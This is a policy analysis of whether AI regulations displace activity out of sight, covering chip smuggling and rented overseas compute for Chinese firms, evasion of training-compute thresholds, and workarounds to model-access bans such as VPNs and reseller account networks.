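In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The table shows the two largest sets of allegations in Epoch's count and two smaller criminal cases.

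| Case | Quantity alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | Indicted |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 missing chips, about 111,000 H100-equivalents | Under criminal investigation, with no charges announced |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | One man and his company pleaded guilty in 2025; two other men accused |
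| A Californian arrested in 2026 | More than $300 million of chips | Accused |

The Gatekeeper figures come from The Straits Times' *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men of trying to smuggle Nvidia chips*, and the Californian case comes from Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

The dollar total in an indictment can be much larger than the value of the hardware that reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, though other passages suggest at least half did. In the Gatekeeper case, Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

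The Megaspeed figure comes from subtraction, like the estimates of hidden cocaine shipments. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, or they might be held legally elsewhere, such as in a warehouse. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

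The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together account for almost 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations, so the estimate could change a lot if the allegations in either case proved unfounded. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

### Renting and building abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China, by renting them from a cloud provider or by having a data centre built in a nearby country and taking most of the space. Estimates of this computing are rough. ChinaTalk put it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, based on known clusters, tender documents and press reports, plus an allowance for sites that nobody had found. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of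 their computing served companies based in China, and none would say.

Data centres are much easier to find than smuggled chips. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. From January to October 2026, the tracked sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, has disclosed that it gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

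Whether this was lawful substitution or unlawful diversion depends on how one reads a 2023 BIS rule. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether this covered a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese customer used it remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that the controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. But in November 2026 BIS claimed that the 2023 rule had always covered such arrangements, at least where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user.

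Moving computing abroad may have made some of it easier for the United States to observe. BIS can see Nvidia sell an H20 to a company in Hangzhou but may learn little about how it is used afterwards. A chip in Johor is in a known building, and its operator has customer records and needs American permission to buy more chips. Until November 2026, though, the US government did not systematically ask for those records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

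The new rule could move the computing again. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese companies will rent from data centres in Virginia instead, which would bring their activity closer to American regulators. They could also rent through foreign intermediaries that hide the real customer. The rule forbids this, but enforcing it depends on data centres finding out who owns their customers. If the companies turn to smugglers or Chinese-made chips, American regulators will see less than before.

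### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales records or American export licences, but they aren't necessarily secret. Their makers publish reports, and some are preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires them to disclose more. ChinaTalk therefore considers its estimate of Chinese-made chips, about 904,000 H100-equivalents, more reliable than its estimates of smuggled or rented ones. Huawei made more than three-quarters of this total. It is less certain how well the chips work in practice compared with their published specifications.

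Some of this production would exist without the export controls, because a large domestic market attracts chipmakers. The controls increased demand for it by removing better foreign chips from the market. But the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which limits domestic production as a substitute, much as automatic reporting limited the use of other tax havens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

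Comparing a projection of China's total AI computing with known chip sales would not reveal how many chips were smuggled, because the projection can be read in two ways. A 2026 report by the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projects 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing in China that year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, and about half that if it refers to 8-bit operations. That difference is larger than most estimates of smuggling.

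### China's total computing

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimates for all four sources, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

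On these figures, smuggled chips provide about 16% of the computing available to Chinese companies. Epoch says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing, partly because its estimate of smuggling is higher and partly because it leaves out remote access.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same total of 2.8 million by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. It calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20% of the whole stock was running at any moment. Its range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, so the close match is partly luck.

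Later estimates of remote access give different totals but similar shares of China's AI computing. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects remote access to provide a quarter of that computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In November 2026 ChinaTalk built a new model and lowered its estimate of the share from more than a third to about a fifth. But it estimated a larger share, a third, for computing in clusters suitable for training the most advanced AI models.

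### Is the leakage large or small?

People who think the controls are failing can point to Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing, or to the new buildings in Johor. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled.

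Others argue that the leakage is small compared with what the controls have kept from China. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were smuggled are only about 3% of the world's stock. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" despite the loopholes.

The displacement share is the amount of computing smuggled into China divided by the fall in open sales to China. That fall is the number of chips Chinese companies would have bought openly without the controls, minus the number they still bought openly, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. Neither comparison uses this denominator. The smuggled share of China's computing measures how much China relies on smugglers, and would be high even if the controls had prevented ten times as many purchases. The share of the world's computing that China smuggled is low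 partly because American companies buy so many chips.

The next table shows how much this matters. It combines ChinaTalk's estimates with three invented figures for the fall in open sales, and assumes the controls caused all the computing in each column.

| Fall in open sales (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled chips only | Smuggled chips and remote access | Adding Chinese-made chips |
|---|---|---|---|
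| 2 million | 23% | 74% | 119% |
| 4 million | 11% | 37% | 60% |
| 8 million | 6% | 18% | 30% |

The controls mostly moved computing elsewhere if open sales fell by 2 million, but mostly prevented it if sales fell by 8 million. The figures in the last two columns are probably too high for any given fall in sales, because Chinese companies would have rented some computing abroad and bought some Chinese chips even without the controls.

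The H20 restriction of 2025 allows a rough check because open sales stopped suddenly. If Chinese companies had been buying H20s at a steady rate for about five quarters, the restriction cut sales by roughly 300,000 chips, or $3.6 billion, a quarter. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, which Epoch converts to about 24,000 chips.

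Even if the restriction caused all of that smuggling, the displacement share would be only 8% by number of chips and 28% by value. It would be almost 100% in H100-equivalents, because the smuggled chips were much faster. But that measure undervalues the H20, whose memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models, according to ChinaTalk. The restriction may therefore have displaced most of the lost training power but much less of the capacity to serve users. All three figures are probably too high, because smugglers were already bringing in chips before April.

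Displaced computing can also arrive late or cost more. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented computing that the November 2026 rule stops would set back the country's most advanced computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Its model covers only hardware, and Chinese developers could narrow the gap in other ways, such as by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

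### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would make smuggled chips easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, and the nearest part of China's coast is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

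Congress has not required location checks on AI chips. In November 2026 the Senate was considering proposals to have the Commerce Department track the chips, and a bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed only the House, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the industry will probably resist building location checks into chips because they are costly and complex.

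CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes tracking shipments. The government would certify distributors, approve the companies that transport chips, and require digital shipping records. These measures could reveal that a chip went missing in transit, but not that someone moved it to China a year after it arrived.

Without automatic location checks, someone has to inspect the chips in person. Nvidia sent staff to inspect one $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch still lists that order among the smuggled chips. Location checks could have shown whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips were in South-East Asia. A chip that stopped responding would still be ambiguous, like a fishing boat that stops broadcasting, because it might be broken, switched off or in China. Even a chip confirmed to be in Malaysia may be used by a company in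 Beijing, which only the data centre's customer records would show.

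## Would limits on large training runs push training out of sight?

Some AI rules depend on how much computing a developer uses to train a model, whereas export controls restrict who can get the chips. The compute-based rules in force in the EU and California mainly require developers to report what they do, so a company has little reason to hide a large training run. A ban on large runs would give it much more reason, and hiding them would become easier as developers needed less compute to reach a given capability.

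### What regulators can see now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Steptoe points out that this duty can arise before training ends, because developers plan their computing in advance. Developers must also test these models, report serious incidents and, on request, provide documents about their computing and energy use.

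Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission's questions did not mean it had found a breach.

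California sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later changes such as fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they govern their AI work, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law sets up reporting of serious safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

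In both places the regulator mostly relies on the developer's own count. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), before the EU law took effect, that the law lacked practical ways to detect violations, such as random inspections.

### Confining large runs to declared sites

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Chip factories would supply only those data centres, and countries would check one another's compliance. People could still run existing models.

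If clusters had to be registered, an unregistered one would break the rules whatever its owner used it for. Inspectors would have a harder job at registered sites, where they would have to tell banned training from permitted uses of the same chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares several plans of this kind. One combines a treaty to prevent superhuman AI for two decades with licences based on compute. Another would stop the production of advanced AI chips so that inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen factories.

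In late 2026, governments were discussing a more modest step than limits on large training runs: an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had signed an initiative for one. The EU backed the initiative, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, but the US government opposed international regulation.

### What large and small sites reveal

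The biggest data centres are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers in November 2026. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find and measure these sites. Satellite images show cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Building and air-quality permits often list the owner and the planned power supply. The resulting estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

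But a developer could pass either legal threshold with a smaller site. The table assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment, and runs at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. The building costs use Epoch's figure of $38 billion per 1,000 MW. New Carlisle uses different chips, so its row shows what H100s could do with the same power.

| Power for computers | H100 chips | Cost to build | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
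|---|---|---|---|
| 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) | 850,000 | $39 billion | 1.7 days |
| 100 MW | 82,000 | $3.8 billion | 18 days |
| 18 MW | 15,000 | $700 million | 100 days |
| 1.8 MW | 1,500 | $70 million | 2.7 years |

A training run at an 18 MW site could pass California's compute threshold in about three months, and one at a 1.8 MW site could pass the EU's in the same time. Epoch generally tracks only sites that will reach about 100 MW, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A buyer of 15,000 advanced chips still leaves invoices, delivery records and electricity bills, but few of these are public.

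As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be easy to find, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But some will be harder to find, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Even a perfect survey of buildings often would not show who was renting the chips or whether they were using them to train a model.

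Barnett points out that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, which makes them easier to track. He adds that the absolute number of untracked chips matters too. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers took into China were about 3% of the world's stock, the total was about 22 million. The 15,000 chips in the 18 MW site would be 0.07% of that, so a register that was 99% complete could still miss many such clusters. A ban that started at 10^28 FLOP would be much easier to police, because a 100-day run of that size would need about 1.5 million H100s.

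### Where else could training go?

Whether a smaller training run counts as displacement depends on what the rule is meant to limit. A ban has worked if a developer obeys it by training a less capable model, but the activity has continued if the developer gets the same capability with less compute or does the same training where nobody checks.

Keeping a training run below the threshold usually results in a less capable model, because it limits compute. A developer can make up some of the difference by building on existing models. The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule spares thousands of small businesses unnecessary paperwork, but the Commission may not hear about some substantial changes.

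Dividing a run among several cloud companies would not legally avoid the EU or California threshold, because both count the total compute behind the model. But it could defeat a check that each cloud company applied to its own customers. If companies had to report anyone who used more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer who bought 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each of three companies would use 1.2 × 10^26 in total without any of them noticing that it had passed the threshold. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) expected malicious customers to try this tactic, which is called structuring.

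Splitting a training run across distant sites slows it because the chips have to exchange results over long distances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. It warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if that progress continues.

Undeclared sites would matter most under a ban. They could run on smuggled chips, and a government could hide one as Iraq hid its enrichment plants. Barnett also worries that governments might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a government that obeyed the ban might then be unable to convince its rivals that it was doing so.

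Developers can also improve a model after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and that none imposes duties based on the computing used to run a model. But once a model has passed the EU threshold, its developer must report serious incidents after release. Running a model for longer also makes each answer more expensive. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results required a great deal of this computing, people might be able to get them only on large clusters that were already being monitored.

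The number of developers who would use these channels depends mainly on how much the rule costs them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $50 million to train. Suppose dividing such a run would add $10 million to its cost and reporting it would add $2 million. A developer that only wants to save money will report it. But if the law bans the run and the model would earn $500 million, the extra $10 million hardly matters, and only the risk of detection and punishment is likely to stop the developer.

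Regulators can test a model that a company sells openly, which makes it hard for the company to conceal how capable the model is. Secret training is therefore more attractive to governments, and to companies that plan to use their models only internally.

### How fast does a fixed threshold erode?

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If it falls by a factor of g each year,

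years until the compute needed falls tenfold = 1 / log₁₀(g)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

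The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on research from 2024. Barnett cites estimates ranging from three to 60 times. A treaty might need to revise its threshold every few years if the low estimates are right, but if the high ones are, the threshold could be out of date before most countries had ratified it.

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how much less compute a fixed capability needs, while others measure how much more capable models become at a fixed amount of compute. The results also depend on which models researchers compare, and there are few to choose from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of 0.4.

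*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in training efficiency may come from training at larger scale, because some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of a 2.83-fold improvement a year would then partly reflect the growth of the largest runs. If that is right, a developer with a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than the average suggests, and the threshold would lose effectiveness more slowly for small clusters, where evasion is easiest.

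A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most intensive training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

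These two problems require opposite changes. The test in EU law is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the Commission may need to raise its threshold as those improve. A treaty against a particular danger, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon, would have to lower its threshold as models with that capability became cheaper to train. Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews that could move a threshold either way.

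### Has anyone avoided a threshold on purpose?

As of late 2026, there were no known documented cases of a developer deliberately shrinking, dividing or hiding a training run to avoid a compute threshold. Researchers describe this as a possibility and take their real examples from banking.

The lack of known cases of evasion is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the EU could not fine developers until August 2026 and few outsiders can check how much compute a model took. US bank reporting suggests that evasion may become more common once regulators start to punish violations. Egan and Heim report that from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the requirement that banks report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

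A developer can also fall below a threshold without trying to. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined test scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Developers have a commercial reason to want smaller models because they are cheaper to run. However, a model a tenth as large takes just as much compute to train if its developer uses ten times as much text, so a smaller model does not always mean a smaller training run.

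Unusually many training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be a sign of deliberate avoidance, especially if no such cluster existed before the law. But outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, they cannot reliably tell 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

California's revenue rule might allow a better comparison, because it places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If only those developers started to favour smaller runs, the law would be a likely cause. But there may be too few companies near that threshold for the comparison to show much.

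### Customer checks by cloud companies

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies verify who owns each customer that buys a very large amount of AI computing, as banks do with their clients. The US export rule of November 2026 already pushes foreign data centres towards such checks. Under their proposal, cloud companies would also share information to spot customers who buy from several of them at once. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

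Cloud companies can count a customer's compute without reading the customer's code or data. They bill by the hour, and Heim and colleagues say customers would find the billing records extremely difficult or impossible to falsify. No single training run can use more compute than the customer buys in total. For example, 10,000 H100s working at full speed for 30 days perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a customer who rented only those chips for that period could not have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP.

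Working out what customers did with the chips is harder. In one experiment, software that monitored how hard the chips were working could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high.

Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs that it should report. If its detection software is wrong 5% of the time, it will flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so only about one flagged job in six would be a run it should report. Investigating the rest could mean asking customers for trade secrets, and some companies sell computing services designed so that even they cannot see the customer's data.

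Customer checks are also less useful where the developer and the cloud company are the same firm or close partners, as they often are at the frontier. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal computing, but a company reporting on itself is not an independent check. The checks could also be expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for computing because the threshold would cover only a few customers.

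### Other triggers

A regulator could instead use a criterion that has little to do with compute, such as company revenue. Revenue is relatively easy to check, and California's revenue requirement spares small developers some of the paperwork, but the requirement also leaves out a small company that makes a dangerous model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

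Capability triggers deal with efficiency improvements more directly than compute thresholds do. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This should help with a model that people can buy or download, but it does little about one the Commission has never heard of. Capability triggers would also make it harder for developers to know in advance which rules apply, because they can estimate compute before training but cannot be sure what the finished model will do.

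### Counting every chip

If officials knew where every advanced chip was, dividing a run or using an undeclared site would be much harder. Barnett and colleagues rate chip shipment tracking and data centre inspections as technologically ready, but not chips that can verify their own location. Their ratings don't cover whether governments would agree to these measures. New chips are easier to count than old ones because a few factories make almost all of them, so inspectors could start counting at the factory gate, as they did with Soviet missiles.

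Lower thresholds would burden lawful users more. If small clusters became powerful enough to train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor universities and small businesses, and perhaps home computers. Puri found that ordinary tasks such as protein research and training recommendation systems needed more computing than the scams and disinformation campaigns he simulated. A limit low enough to stop those campaigns would therefore also stop much of the lawful work.

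To slow the erosion, Barnett proposes restricting research that makes AI training more efficient, and suggests that officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Efficiency research also makes lawful AI cheaper and reduces its electricity use. Researchers who objected could move to countries that refused to cooperate, taking their knowledge with them.

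## Do limits on releasing or using AI models move their use elsewhere?

Limits on AI models can cover who may use a model, whether its developer releases it, or what an organisation's staff may do with it. They affect visibility differently from limits on training. A company still receives every question from a banned user who regains access to its chatbot, but receives none from a user who switches to a downloaded model.

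### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) looked for the ban's effect among more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

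Among Italian programmers on GitHub who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release (a published, finished version of their software) on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

The drop was small in absolute terms. The sample had about 960 such Italians, of whom about 2.4%, or 23 people, would normally publish a release on a given day. The ban stopped roughly 12 of them. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

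*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first study with a larger one, which covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison group. It found no significant change in overall output. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems, while less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to record some work on each of the first two working days after the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down. The halving of releases in the first study is therefore weak evidence that the ban disrupted programming in general.

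Both studies found signs that Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, which hide a user's location through unlisted computers, was about 10% higher over the week. Use of ordinary Tor connections, which are easier to block, hardly changed.

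These figures don't show what share of ChatGPT use was displaced, because neither study counted its Italian users before or during the ban. Some people who searched for a VPN may never have used one. Others may have switched to a different AI tool, since GitHub's coding assistant, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude all remained available. The programmers' quick recovery could reflect VPN use, a switch to other tools, or programmers managing without ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on office computers, so some of the use may have moved to people's homes.

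### Users in countries that companies don't serve

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether scientists there used it anyway. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", so the researchers trained software to recognise this style and applied it to the abstracts of preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

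By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries where OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT. The first major Chinese chatbot didn't open to the general public until the end of that month, so a legal substitute does not explain the difference.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, but their evidence shows only that many people got around it, not that it had no effect. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where most scientists write in a second language and have more reason to want help. Suppose 30% of these scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal, and the restriction halved that to 15%. They would still use it more than scientists elsewhere. To account for the language difference, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official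 language, and again found more use where OpenAI prohibited it. But those countries may differ in other ways that affect demand.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it draws on its own records to accuse three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged aim was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

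According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In a later letter, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models*, Anthropic alleged another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, through almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. Alibaba had no comment.

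These are accusations by a competitor that wants governments to act, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Even if they are accurate, the rise from 16 million to 28.8 million exchanges may partly reflect better detection. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI made similar claims in a memo to a congressional committee, saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

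Some of the workarounds were much simpler. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relays a July *Financial Times* investigation. Ant reportedly gave staff Claude accounts belonging to its Singapore company, while ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they used through VPNs. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

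Unofficial resellers also serve individual researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls these resellers shadow APIs and attributes their growth to both regional limits and high official prices. Removing the regional limits would therefore not bring all of this trade back to the official channel. The paper's subtitle refers to "deceptive model claims", so a customer who pays for a leading American model may not get it.

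### Hidden users are not always displaced users

Most of the people described in these reports hid what they were doing within the monitored channel. Anthropic still received their prompts, and says it used the attached metadata to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours.

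Resellers hide more, because Anthropic sees the question but may not know who asked it. If a researcher gives up on Claude and downloads a Chinese model instead, Anthropic can't see that use at all. Company logs can't be used to count people who switch this way, so the 2026 accounts contain a lot of information about concealment and very little about displacement.

To enforce its limits on use, Anthropic now checks signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, which a VPN does not change, according to Free Press Journal. The time zone is weak evidence of where someone is, since a traveller may leave a laptop on home time and an evader can change the setting. The company has also reportedly required identity documents from suspicious accounts.

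In October 2026, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* reported complaints from Hong Kong about sudden account closures, including one from a person who had used Claude through a VPN for about six months. Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs. A policy that took effect on 12 November made access depend on both location and company ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that some users said they had lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

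To learn whether these closures displaced anyone, a researcher would have to follow the people who lost their accounts. If most opened another Claude account, Anthropic could still see their prompts. If most moved to a model on their own computer, Anthropic enforced its policy but could no longer see what they were doing. Which outcome is better may depend on whether the policy is meant to keep rivals from using the model or to help the company learn what they are working on.

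### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, citing national security, only days after Anthropic released it (Android Authority, 2026). FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended*, an unofficial guide, says the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone on 13 June. On 30 June it announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison, 2026).

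A VPN could not restore access, because the models were unavailable in every country. Users could only wait or choose another model. The suspension would have been a good opportunity to measure substitution between models, but there appear to be no public usage data from those 18 days.

The most useful figures would be daily use of Anthropic's older models, rival companies' models and open-weight models before, during and after the suspension. Even these would have limits, because Fable 5 was so new that few people can have come to depend on it, and most could return to what they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year might produce a very different response.

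### Staff who use AI without permission

Employers can also restrict AI, for example by forbidding staff to paste company documents into a public chatbot. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Leaders at 69% of the organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

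This is a share of organisations, not employees, so it could be high even if very few people broke the rules. In a company of 500 where each employee has a 1% chance of using a forbidden tool, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The survey also counted organisations that only suspected such use together with those that had evidence of it, and its respondents were managers responsible for such risks.

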